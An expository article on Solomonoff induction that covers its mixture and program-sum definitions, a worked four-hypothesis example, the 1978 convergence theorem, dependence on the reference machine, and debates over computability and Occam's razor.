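# Solomonoff induction: a method for predicting observations, not for choosing actions

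## What the method takes in and what it gives out

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. It takes in the symbols received so far and gives out a probability for each possible next symbol. It gets these probabilities by averaging the forecasts of every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A hypothesis counts for more if its description is short and if it gave high probability to the symbols that arrived. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed the method in 1964, and theorists still treat it as a standard for judging other ways of learning from data.

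Solomonoff induction predicts observations. Its definition has no step that chooses an action or picks a winning program, though people often read the method as a recipe for deciding what to do or as a contest that rewards successful programs.

### One symbol at a time

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) formulates the problem in terms of bits. At time $t$, a predictor has received a sequence $x = x_1 \dots x_t$, where each $x_i$ is 0 or 1. This sequence, the *observation stream*, is its only data. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible value of the next bit, then receives that bit, adds it to the sequence, and forecasts again. A predictor is therefore a function from finite binary sequences to probability distributions over $\{0,1\}$.

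Restricting the method to bits loses very little generality. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, point out that a binary string can encode any sequence over a finite set of possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that one can also restate classification and regression problems as sequence prediction.

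### Measures, mixtures and weights

A *measure* assigns a probability to every finite sequence. Write $\mu(x)$ for the probability that the stream begins with $x$, and $\epsilon$ for the empty sequence. Two conditions must hold:

$$\mu(\epsilon) = 1, \qquad \mu(x0) + \mu(x1) = \mu(x).$$

A fair coin gives every sequence of length $t$ the probability $2^{-t}$. A coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7 gives the sequence 110 the probability $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.147$. Deterministic rules are also measures. The rule "alternate, starting with 0" gives probability 1 to 0, 01, 010 and so on, and probability 0 to everything else.

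Any measure yields a forecast by division. The probability of bit $b$ after $x$ is

$$\mu(b \mid x) = \frac{\mu(xb)}{\mu(x)}.$$

Multiplying the one-step forecasts together gives $\mu(x)$ back, so a measure and its predictor each determine the other, provided the measure gives no finite sequence probability zero. In this theory, a hypothesis is such an assignment of probabilities. The literature also calls it an *environment*, although at this stage it is just a function of bits, with no agent involved.

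Now take a list of measures $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ and give each a positive *prior weight* $w_i$, fixed before any data, with the weights adding up to at most one. Their *mixture* is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(x).$$

The mixture forecasts by the same division as any other measure. Substituting $\mu_i(xb) = \mu_i(x)\,\mu_i(b \mid x)$ shows what that forecast consists of:

$$\xi(b \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, \mu_i(b \mid x), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{w_i\, \mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

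So the mixture's forecast is an average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The averaging uses *posterior weights* $w_i(x)$, each of which is the prior weight times the *likelihood* $\mu_i(x)$, the probability the hypothesis gave to the observations that occurred. Dividing by $\xi(x)$ makes the weights add up to one. When a new bit $b$ arrives, the weights change by

$$w_i(xb) = w_i(x)\, \frac{\mu_i(b \mid x)}{\xi(b \mid x)}.$$

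Suppose the mixture gave probability 0.4 to the bit that was observed. Bayes' theorem then doubles the weight of a hypothesis that gave the bit probability 0.8, reduces the weight of one that gave it 0.1 to a quarter of its old value, and permanently eliminates one that gave it 0. The update uses only the old weights, the bit, and the probabilities that the hypotheses had already assigned to it.

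No term in the mixture's sum is negative, so $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ for every hypothesis and every sequence. This property, called *dominance*, means that the mixture never gives a sequence less than a fixed fraction of the probability that any one hypothesis gives it. Sterkenburg uses dominance and a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins to derive the basic guarantee that, if the stream comes from some $\mu_i$ on the list, the mixture's forecasts converge to those of $\mu_i$ with probability one.

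### Why the hypotheses are semimeasures

The obvious list to use is the list of all computable measures, those whose values an algorithm can calculate to any accuracy. There are only countably many algorithms, so a mixture over all of them exists on paper, and the guarantee covers every one. Unfortunately no algorithm can produce that list, and the mixture over it is not itself computable. (Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence.)

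Computability theory has a standard way around this sort of obstacle. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that always finish, so the theory works with a list of all programs, including those that get stuck. Solomonoff induction applies the same idea to probabilities, using a *monotone Turing machine*, an idealised computer that reads an input tape and writes an output tape, both from left to right, without ever erasing what it has written. If the input is a sequence of coin flips, the output is random, and $\lambda_T(x)$ denotes the probability that machine $T$ produces output beginning with $x$.

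Some machines stop writing. Imagine one that reads a single bit. If the bit is 0 it prints zeros for ever; if the bit is 1 it prints a 1 and then nothing more. Here $\lambda_T(1) = \tfrac12$, but $\lambda_T(10) + \lambda_T(11) = 0$. Half of the probability has leaked away at that point. A function that permits such leaks is a *semimeasure*:

$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x).$$

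The semimeasures these machines give are *lower semicomputable*, a weaker property than being computable, which means that an algorithm can approximate them from below. The algorithm runs $T$ on more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding up the probability of the inputs that have produced $x$ so far. The running total never falls, and it converges to $\lambda_T(x)$. Apart from a technicality about the empty string that Wood and colleagues correct, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the ones that monotone machines give. An algorithm can list the machines, so it can list the semimeasures.

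There is less agreement about what the leak means. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a forum post, compares it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg is unconvinced, because if binary sequences can encode anything, they can also encode the end of the universe. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for getting a class that contains its own universal mixture. His account fits the mathematics better, since the definition requires the leak whether or not anyone can interpret it.

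### The two standard forms

Because the machines form a list, one machine can imitate them all. Give each machine $T_i$ a binary code $I(i)$, chosen so that no code is the beginning of another. A *universal monotone machine* $U$ reads a code, recognises where it ends, and from then on behaves as the machine it names:

$$U(I(i)\,p) = T_i(p).$$

One standard definition runs this machine on coin flips. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write it as a sum over programs:

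$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that coin flips spell out $p$. The sum counts only minimal programs, meaning those that would not produce the required output without their last bit. Otherwise it would count the same coin flips again for each longer program that starts with $p$.

The other definition is a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$, known as the *universal mixture*:

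$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x), \qquad w_i > 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i \le 1.$$

The weights must be lower semicomputable. The usual choice, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses, is $w_i = 2^{-K(i)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(i)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $i$.

The two formulas look unalike, since one adds up deterministic programs and the other averages probabilistic hypotheses. To get from the first to the second, sort the programs by the code they start with. Every program that makes $U$ print anything has the form $I(i)\,p$, so

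$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-|I(i)|} \sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|} = \sum_i 2^{-|I(i)|}\, \lambda_{T_i}(x).$$

The inner sum is the semimeasure of machine $T_i$, and the factor in front is its prior weight. Random bits at the start of the program select a hypothesis, and the bits after them serve as that hypothesis's random input.

The converse starts from any universal mixture with weights $w_i$. Each weight can be written as a sum of powers of two, $w_i = \sum_j 2^{-k_{ij}}$. Because the weights add up to at most one, each term can be given a code of length $k_{ij}$ such that no code is a prefix of another. A machine that reads one of these codes and then imitates $T_i$ has a sum over programs equal to the mixture. Wood and colleagues prove both directions and conclude that the two constructions define exactly the same class of functions, again leaving aside the empty string.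 Earlier work had shown only that the two agree up to constant factors.

The theorem is about classes, in the sense that for any particular machine $U$, some choice of weights reproduces its $M$ exactly. If you choose a machine and a set of weights independently, the two results need only agree up to a constant factor, and their forecasts can differ. The choice of machine matters most when the stream is short.

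As with ordinary mixtures, $M$ dominates every machine on the list, meaning that $M(x) \ge 2^{-|I(i)|}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x)$. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still states the property in this form. But a semimeasure can have this property without being a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues take a dominating semimeasure and adjust it so that each possible first bit has probability exactly one half. The new function still dominates but loses no probability at the first step, and they show that a universal mixture must lose some probability at every step.

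Sterkenburg uses another equivalence to question how much the program lengths matter. Replacing the fair coin flips with almost any other computable source of randomness leaves the class of predictors unchanged, although $2^{-|p|}$ no longer appears in the formula. He concludes that dominance accounts for the method's reliability and that the preference for short programs adds no provable benefit. That seems right for the convergence guarantee, but the prior weights still affect how soon the forecasts become good.

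The update rule is the one for ordinary mixtures, with $\nu_i$ in place of $\mu_i$. It can also be described in terms of programs. The update starts with all infinite strings of coin flips that make $U$ print $x$. When bit $b$ arrives, it keeps the strings on which $U$ goes on to print $b$ and discards the rest, including those on which $U$ prints nothing more. The forecast $M(b \mid x)$ is the share of strings that survive. The surviving strings gain no weight, and their share rises only because the total shrinks.

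The same predictor can be written as a mixture of hypotheses with different sets of weights. The discussion under *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives an example with three hypotheses: $\nu_0$, $\nu_1$, and their equal mixture $\nu$. Weights of one third on each give the same probabilities as weights of one half on $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$ and none on $\nu$. Anyone who wants to name the "winning" hypothesis therefore has to choose a set of weights first.

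### Solomonoff in 1964, Levin around 1970

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offered four models for extrapolating a sequence of symbols. In one, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. The sum over programs developed from this model. Another, as Sterkenburg notes, is the mixture over computable measures, which Solomonoff recognized was not itself computable. He thought it likely but not certain that the first model was equivalent to the other three, and he wrote in the abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented."

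According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff's work seems to have received little attention until 1968, when the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who had reached similar ideas independently, began to cite it.

Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the missing framework. *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, his 1970 survey with Zvonkin, defines a semi-computable measure (now called a lower semicomputable semimeasure) as the distribution of a machine's output when its input is random. Levin proved that these are exactly the ones an algorithm can approximate from below, and that there is a universal one, which dominates all the rest up to constants. The survey notes that the computable measures have no such universal element, and gives this as a reason for introducing the wider class. Wood and colleagues also credit Levin with the mixture form.

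The observed sequence is the method's only data, so anything else a person knows has to go into the sequence before it can affect the forecast. After $n$ zeros in a row, the universal measure gives a probability of roughly $1/n$, for most $n$, that the next symbol is a 1. In their survey, Zvonkin and Levin apply this to the sun, which has risen every day for 10,000 years. They say that a probability of about 1 in 3,650,000 that it will fail to rise tomorrow would be right only for someone whose entire information about the sun was the count of sunrises.

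### A predictor that exists only in the limit

No algorithm computes $M$, but one can approach it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ to the total each time a minimal program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The forecast is harder to approximate because it is a ratio, $M(xb)/M(x)$. The estimates of both parts increase at unknown rates, so the estimate of the ratio can rise and fall many times before it settles. Leike and Hutter prove that the conditional forecast is *limit-computable*, but not computable in any stronger sense. This means that some algorithm produces estimates that converge to the right value, but there is no general way to tell how close the current estimate is.

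Solomonoff rescales the forecasts at each step so that they add up to one, keeping the ratio between the probabilities of 1 and 0. This gives a proper measure, but it too is only limit-computable. Another option is to discard every program that eventually stops printing. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the result is not even limit-computable.

Researchers disagree about how much the incomputability of Solomonoff induction matters. In 2009, Solomonoff claimed in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that it "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction." Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster has to stop calculating at some point and announce a number. If a computable procedure decides when to stop, the procedure as a whole is a computable predictor, and it loses the universal guarantee. Both can be right, because an approximation may predict well in practice without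 the guarantee, but its success then needs separate evidence.

Leike and Hutter cite a strong guarantee for the ideal predictor. If the expected number of errors is $E$ for a forecaster who knows the true measure, it is $E + O(\sqrt{E})$ for Solomonoff induction, so the excess grows no faster than the square root of $E$.

### What a decision or a game would need

A decision problem needs a set of *actions* to pick from and *payoffs*, numbers that measure how good each result of an action is. It also needs a *decision rule* that turns forecasts and payoffs into an action, such as "take the action with the highest expected payoff". When decisions repeat, as in the reinforcement learning problems in the second half of Leike and Hutter's paper, the agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. A *policy* then gives an action for every possible history.

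A game adds *players*, normally at least two. Each player has a *strategy set*, the policies open to that player, and a payoff that can depend on what the others do.

| Element | What the definition of Solomonoff induction has |
|---|---|
| Actions | None. Each hypothesis is a function of observed symbols only. |
| Payoffs | None. Weights depend on probabilities, and no result counts as better than another. |
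| Decision rule | None. The output is a probability for each symbol, and the calculation ends there. |
| Players | None. One function makes forecasts, and the hypotheses inside it have no options. |
| Strategy sets | None. The list of semimeasures is a list of hypotheses, and all of them stay in the sum. |

The mixture averages the predictions of all the programs on its list, and a higher posterior weight only increases a program's contribution to that average. The mixture never selects one program to act on, as a player selects a strategy from a strategy set and plays it. The last row is the easiest to misread because a long list of programs with weights that rise and fall looks like a set of strategies under selection.

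Stating a forecast can be treated as an action by scoring each forecast and choosing the one with the best expected score. This adds a payoff and a decision rule but does not change the function $M$. Whoever defines $M$ must also choose a universal machine, but does so before the first symbol arrives.

Rathmanner and Hutter value forecasts because good decisions depend on them, but they use Solomonoff's method only for inference and leave the choice of actions to decision theory. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, combines the two by adding the parts that Solomonoff's method lacks.

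The phrase "the agent's observation stream", common in this literature, can blur the distinction between predicting observations and choosing actions. The word "agent's" identifies whose data the method predicts. The method can also predict a thermometer's readings, though a thermometer makes no choices. If the stream belongs to something that does make choices, those choices affect the forecast only through the symbols the method receives.

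## A short sequence of bits, worked by hand

Four hypotheses are enough to go through the whole calculation by hand. Their prior weights come from a *reference machine*, the universal machine that someone picks before any data arrive and whose codes for the hypotheses set the weights. A code of $k$ bits gives a prior weight of $2^{-k}$. Suppose the machine has these codes:

| Hypothesis | Code length | Prior weight | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
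|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 |
| Alternate 1 and 0, starting with 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 and 0 in turn |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Biased coin | 4 bits | 1/16 | 3/4 |

The weights add up to 9/16, which leaves at most 7/16 for all the other hypotheses in the universal mixture. This example ignores those hypotheses to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Four bits and then a fifth

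Let the stream begin 1010. For each hypothesis, multiply the prior weight by the likelihood of those four bits:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{always 1:}\quad & \tfrac14 \times 0 = 0\\
\text{alternate:}\quad & \tfrac18 \times 1 = \tfrac{512}{4096}\\
\text{fair coin:}\quad & \tfrac18 \times \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac{32}{4096}\\
\text{biased coin:}\quad & \tfrac1{16} \times \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac{9}{4096}
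\end{aligned}
$$

The total, 553/4096, is the probability $\xi(1010)$ that the mixture gave to the stream. Dividing each product by it gives posterior weights of 0, 512/553, 32/553 and 9/553. The forecast for the fifth bit is the average of the four forecasts with these weights:

$$\xi(1 \mid 1010) = \tfrac{512}{553}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{32}{553}\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac{9}{553}\cdot\tfrac34 \approx 0.967.$$

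Updating one bit at a time gives the same numbers. In the table below, the first row shows the rescaled prior weights, and the last row shows the result if the fifth bit is 0.

| Received so far | Always 1 | Alternate | Fair coin | Biased coin | Forecast for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.861 |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.744 | 0.186 | 0.070 | 0.890 |
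| 101 | 0 | 0.837 | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| 1010 | 0 | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.016 | 0.967 |
| 10100 | 0 | 0 | 0.877 | 0.123 | 0.531 |

The biased coin's weight falls after the first bit, even though that bit was a 1 and the coin favours 1s. A hypothesis gains weight only when it assigns the observed bit a higher probability than the mixture does, and here the biased coin assigned 0.75 while the mixture assigned 0.861.

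The 0 in fifth place contradicts "alternate", which had 93 per cent of the weight, and all of that weight moves to the two coins. The fair coin's product is now 64/16384 and the biased coin's is 9/16384, so their posterior weights are 64/73 and 9/73. The fair coin's product has halved, from 1/128 to 1/256, and its share rises fifteenfold only because the total has shrunk by a factor of thirty.

### An average over programs, not the shortest program

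A common summary of Solomonoff induction is that it picks the shortest program that generates the data. The example shows where that goes wrong.

A program that describes 1010 using the fair coin has to name the coin in three bits and then spell out the four tosses, for a total of seven bits. The biased coin needs about 8.8 bits in the same way, and "alternate" needs only three. So "alternate" is the shortest description, and someone who follows the summary predicts with certainty that the next bit is 1. But the next bit is 0, which this forecaster gave probability 0, so the log loss is infinite. The mixture gave the 0 a probability of 0.033, for a loss of 4.9 bits. Because the mixture included both coins all along, it needs no special rule for moving its predictions away from "alternate".

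Averaging can favor a different bit from the one the shortest program predicts. Suppose one program of three bits and five programs of five bits have all reproduced the data so far. The short one predicts a 1, and the five longer ones predict a 0. The short program has a weight of 1/8 and the longer ones have a combined weight of 5/32, so the mixture gives the 0 a probability of 5/9.

In the full theory, too, the shortest program cannot stand in for the sum over all programs. Sterkenburg notes that a predictor giving each sequence the weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its shortest program, does not match that sum even up to a constant factor. The sum was also Solomonoff's original goal. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he introduced the length of the shortest program as an auxiliary concept on the way to a universal prior probability. Methods that select a model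 by its description length came later. The obituary traces the best known, Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, to Solomonoff's work, though Rissanen called the role of the complexity theory "inspirational, only".

Averaging the hypotheses' predictions with posterior weights gives the best expected score under log loss or squared error, but not under every scoring rule. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows this with two hypotheses, all 1s with weight 3/4 and all 0s with weight 1/4. Under squared Hellinger error, which compares the square roots of probabilities, a forecast of 9/10 that the first bit is 1 does better on average than the mixture's 3/4.

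### Dominance and the 1978 convergence theorem

The guarantee for the mixture rests on dominance, the inequality $\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every hypothesis $\mu$ with prior weight $w_\mu$. In the example, with "alternate" as $\mu$, it gives $553/4096 \ge 512/4096$ after 1010. After the fifth bit the right-hand side for "alternate" is 0, but the fair coin's term still gives $73/16384 \ge 64/16384$. Taking logarithms turns dominance into a statement about losses:

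$$-\ln \xi(x) \;\le\; -\ln \mu(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most a fixed amount on every sequence. For the universal mixture, *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives the underlying lower bound: the mixture assigns each sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns it, up to a fixed factor, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity.

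In 1978 Solomonoff turned dominance into a limit on the total error. Suppose a source $\mu$ generates the stream. At each step, take the difference between the mixture's probability and the source's own probability for each possible bit, square the two differences and add them. Writing $x_{<t}$ for the bits before time $t$, the theorem is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \big(\xi(b \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(b \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

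The total expected squared error over an infinite stream is at most the natural logarithm of one over the source's prior weight. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2008) gives half this limit because he counts only the squared error in the predicted probability of a 1.

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that $\ln\big(\mu(x)/\xi(x)\big)$ is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. (If the prior weights add up to less than one, rescaling them only lowers this limit.) Both probabilities are products of one-step forecasts, so the logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. Averaging over the streams that $\mu$ could produce turns each term into a *relative entropy*, the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from using the mixture's forecast instead of the true one. Relative entropy is never smaller than the squared error, so the expected total of the squared errors is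 also at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$.

If the true source is "alternate", the limit in the example is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The actual total over the infinite stream 101010… is about 0.94. Of this, 0.85 comes from the second bit, when "always 1" still had over half the weight.

The theorem assumes that the true source is on the list. If the source is instead a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.6, which is not one of the four hypotheses, then with probability one the weight ends up on the fair coin, the closer of the two coins on the list, and the forecasts settle at 0.5. The squared error is then 0.02 at every step, so the total is infinite. The universal mixture avoids this case because it includes every coin with a computable bias, along with every other computable measure. It assumes only that some algorithm can calculate the source's probabilities. Sterkenburg points out that this is still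 an assumption about the world, and that it is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knows, nature does not have to conform to the limits that computability puts on statisticians.

The list is otherwise unrestricted. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves convergence and error bounds for arbitrary classes of hypotheses, arbitrary weights and any finite alphabet. Solomonoff's own proof concerned the rescaled version of the universal predictor, whose forecasts add up to one. He credits Peter Gács with extending it to the version without rescaling, whose forecasts can add up to less than one. The limit is larger for that version.

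A finite total also allows large errors at late times. The theorem excludes only errors that stay above a fixed multiple of $1/n$ forever, where $n$ is the number of bits. This is weaker than Solomonoff's inference that the individual errors must shrink faster than $1/n$. For example, a source that prints a million 1s and then only 0s has a short description, but the mixture will still wrongly forecast a 1 with great confidence at the million-and-first bit. Solomonoff describes a similar case in a related setting, where a predictor answers algebra questions until its errors are small and then starts to receive linguistics questions. A source that can answer both kinds has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the limit on the total error is higher and allows new mistakes. Since we don't know the source's description length in advance, we can't use the theorem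 to calculate how many errors are still to come.

### A different reference machine

Everything so far depends on code lengths that came from one machine. Suppose another machine needs ten bits to describe "alternate", and keeps the other codes as they were. The prior weight of "alternate" drops from 1/8 to 1/1024, and the products after 1010 become 4, 32 and 9 over 4096. The posterior weights are now 4/45, 32/45 and 9/45, and the forecast for a 1 is

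$$\tfrac{4}{45}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{32}{45}\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac{9}{45}\cdot\tfrac34 \approx 0.594,$$

where the first machine gave 0.967. With more data the two come together. After twelve alternating bits, the forecasts are about 0.984 and 0.9999.

The forecast reverses on a less natural machine that has a two-bit code for the hypothesis "1010, then only 0s" and the original codes for the other four. The extra hypothesis fits the first four bits perfectly, so its product is 1024/4096, and the forecast for a 1 drops to 0.339. No finite amount of data rules out machines like this, because someone can always define one with a short code for the bits seen so far followed by an unexpected continuation.

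The *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff proved, limits how much the choice of machine matters. If machine $U$ can imitate machine $V$ by first reading a code of $c$ bits, then dominance gives $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$ for every $x$. Switching from $V$ to $U` therefore adds at most $c \ln 2$ to the total log loss, however long the stream. But $c$ can be arbitrarily large. The forecasts from any two universal machines converge with probability one when the source is computable. Sterkenburg adds, however, that for every pair of such predictors there are individual sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

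Solomonoff changed his mind about how much the choice of machine matters. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, quotes him as saying that for quite some time he saw the dependence on the machine as "a serious flaw in the concept". He looked for an objective machine, did not find one, and came to treat the choice as a way to include prior knowledge. Solomonoff explains that a researcher who expects certain concepts to be useful gives them short codes on the reference machine. The true source then has a shorter description, which lowers the limit on the error. Markus Müller later tried to define a machine-independent version of the theory and concluded that it was impossible to remove the dependence completely.

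Choosing a machine is then the same as choosing a prior in ordinary Bayesian statistics. This position is reasonable, but it implies that the data alone can't determine a single correct forecast.

### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known problems with the method are that its forecasts depend on the machine and that no algorithm can compute them. Defenders usually answer that the dependence fades as data accumulate and that algorithms can approximate the forecasts. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that these two answers do not work together. According to Sterkenburg's account of the dilemma, the convergence result holds for the ideal predictors, but two computable approximations need not converge to the same forecasts, even when the source is computable.

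The four-hypothesis mixture is itself a computable predictor, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it. The argument builds a sequence on which a given computable predictor fails, by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Here the first forecast for a 1 is 0.861, so the sequence starts with 0, which eliminates "always 1" and "alternate". From then on the forecast for a 1 is a weighted average of 1/2 and 3/4, which is always above one half, so every later bit is also 0. The sequence that defeats this mixture is therefore 0000…, which is about as simple as a sequence can be. Even after a thousand 0s, the mixture still gives a 1 at least as high a probability as a 0.

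If we replace "always 1" with "always 0" and keep the weights, this second mixture gives another 0 a probability of about 0.9998 after ten 0s. Both mixtures are computable and are finite pieces of the same universal mixture, yet they disagree forever on this stream. Adding "always 0" to the first mixture fixes this failure, but we can then use the diagonal argument to construct another sequence that the enlarged mixture fails to predict, as we can for any computable predictor, however large.

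A defender can reply that the reasoner's real probabilities are the ideal ones, which do converge, and that a computer's approximations are only estimates of them, with some error. The defender would then have to explain how a physical reasoner can hold probabilities that no algorithm can calculate, when everything the reasoner says and does comes from the approximations.

Another reply is to accept only approximations that agree on which sequences are possible, so that they converge to one another. Each approximation must then exclude some computable sequences in advance, so the defender can no longer claim to detect every computable pattern. Or the defender can adopt Solomonoff's later view and admit that the machine expresses prior knowledge. This avoids the dilemma because it doesn't rely on convergence to make the forecasts objective.

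Solomonoff also compares approximations by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the data, then adding up the results. In his account, the best a forecaster can do is find the set of hypotheses with the largest total in the time available. By this standard, the second mixture is better than the first once the 0s arrive. The measure is useful, but the weights still depend on someone's choice of machine. Sterkenburg also points out that for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore does not, on its own, rule out any computable predictor.

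### Does simplicity do any work?

Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs, and the 1978 theorem shows that its forecasts converge to the truth. Together, these facts look like a mathematical proof that simplicity leads to truth. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi come close to saying this in the standard textbook, where they announce a proof that "compression is almost always the best strategy".

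Sterkenburg argues that the proof does not show this. The theorem holds for any countable list of hypotheses and any positive weights, because it relies on dominance, which requires only that the true source have some weight. If we exchange the weights of "always 1" and the biased coin in the example, the hypothesis with the longest code has weight 1/4 and the one with the shortest has 1/16, and the same proof still gives convergence. The limit on the error falls from $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$ to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if the source is the biased coin, and rises by the same amount if the source is "always 1".

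On his account, the assumption that does matter is *effectiveness*. A source is effective if an algorithm can approximate it from below. The predictor gives weight to all effective sources and is reliable if the source generating the data is effective. He notes that this reliability follows from the assumption built into the predictor.

Defenders of the simplicity reading can point to the size of the limit. With the usual weights it is about $K \ln 2$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source, so the mixture is guaranteed to learn simple sources quickly. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats the theorem as the key result that justifies using the method for long sequences of low complexity. Defenders can also use a counting argument. The weights on an infinite list must add up to at most one, so only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight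 above any given positive level. Since only finitely many descriptions are shorter than any given length, every prior must give very little weight to nearly all of the hypotheses with long descriptions.

Sterkenburg replies that "short" has no meaning until someone chooses a language. Every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so any of them can be described as preferring simplicity by its own measure. The same reply applies to the counting argument, which holds in every language and so gives no reason to choose one over another.

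A universal mixture can have weights unrelated to simplicity, such as weights that fall extremely fast along an arbitrary list of the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The mixture with weights $2^{-K(i)}$ is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears on that list with some positive weight $v$. By dominance, the first mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the simplicity-weighted mixture by at most $\ln(1/v)$. So a guarantee that favours short descriptions holds for every universal mixture, up to a constant, even if nobody built that preference into the weights. This supports Sterkenburg's claim that the preference is not an extra ingredient that makes the method reliable. It also means that nobody who uses a universal mixture can avoid the preference altogether.

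Weighting hypotheses by their length in the languages people use is a good idea if the sources people encounter have short descriptions in those languages. None of this shows whether they do. The evidence for weighting by length comes from experience with such sources, because the theorem holds equally well for weights that favour something else.

In 2016 Sterkenburg thought it more promising to treat effectiveness as a limit on forecasters than as a limit on nature. If every prediction method people could design is effective, then the universal mixture will eventually do as well as any of them, whatever produces the stream. By 2026 he had become more doubtful, because the mixture's forecasts are only limit-computable, not effective, so by the same assumption it is not a method people could use.

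## A camera in the world: hypotheses about what one observer sees

The hypotheses in the worked example were coins and simple rules, which produced bits without describing a world that the bits came from. Suppose instead that the observation stream is the recording from a video camera in a street, and the task is to predict its next bit. A program can now simulate an entire universe from laws of physics and a starting state, then output the bits that the camera records in the simulation.

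The sum for $M(x)$ includes only programs whose output begins with the recorded bits $x$. A program that simulates the universe and prints the position of every particle in turn is excluded at the first bit that differs from the recording, even if its physics is perfect. To be included, the program also needs a *locator*, a part that finds the camera in the simulated universe, reads the right physical quantity from it, and prints the readings in the camera's format.

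### Laws and an address

The bits of the locator count towards the program's length like any others. Take two programs that have both reproduced the recording so far:

| Program | Laws | Locator | Total | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 bits | 300 bits | 700 bits | $2^{-700}$ |
| Second | 450 bits | 100 bits | 550 bits | $2^{-550}$ |

The first set of laws might produce an enormous universe full of similar streets, so the camera has a long address. The second might produce a smaller universe in which the camera is easy to find. The second program starts with $2^{150}$ times the weight of the first, a factor of about $10^{45}$, although its laws are 50 bits longer. Comparing only the laws would favour the first by a factor of $2^{50}$.

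While both programs fit perfectly, no observation changes this ratio. It can change if the programs give probabilities instead of definite bits. Suppose the first program's log loss is 0.01 bits lower per recorded bit. That program then makes up its 150-bit disadvantage after 15,000 recorded bits, which a video camera produces in a fraction of a second. The length of the address therefore matters most when the recording is short or the hypotheses fit equally well.

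The fair coin is still on the list. Its code is three bits long, so it gives a recording of $n$ bits a total weight of $2^{-(n+3)}$. The coin outweighs both universes until the recording is about 550 bits long. After 1,000 bits, the second program has $2^{453}$ times the coin's weight.

### Hutter's theories of everything

In physics, a theory of everything normally covers only the laws. Hutter (2009) argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that such a theory predicts nothing until someone adds the observer's location. His extreme case is the string made by writing the counting numbers in binary, in order: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. Every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including a complete digital film of our universe. A very short program prints this string, but specifying where the film starts takes about as many bits as the film itself.

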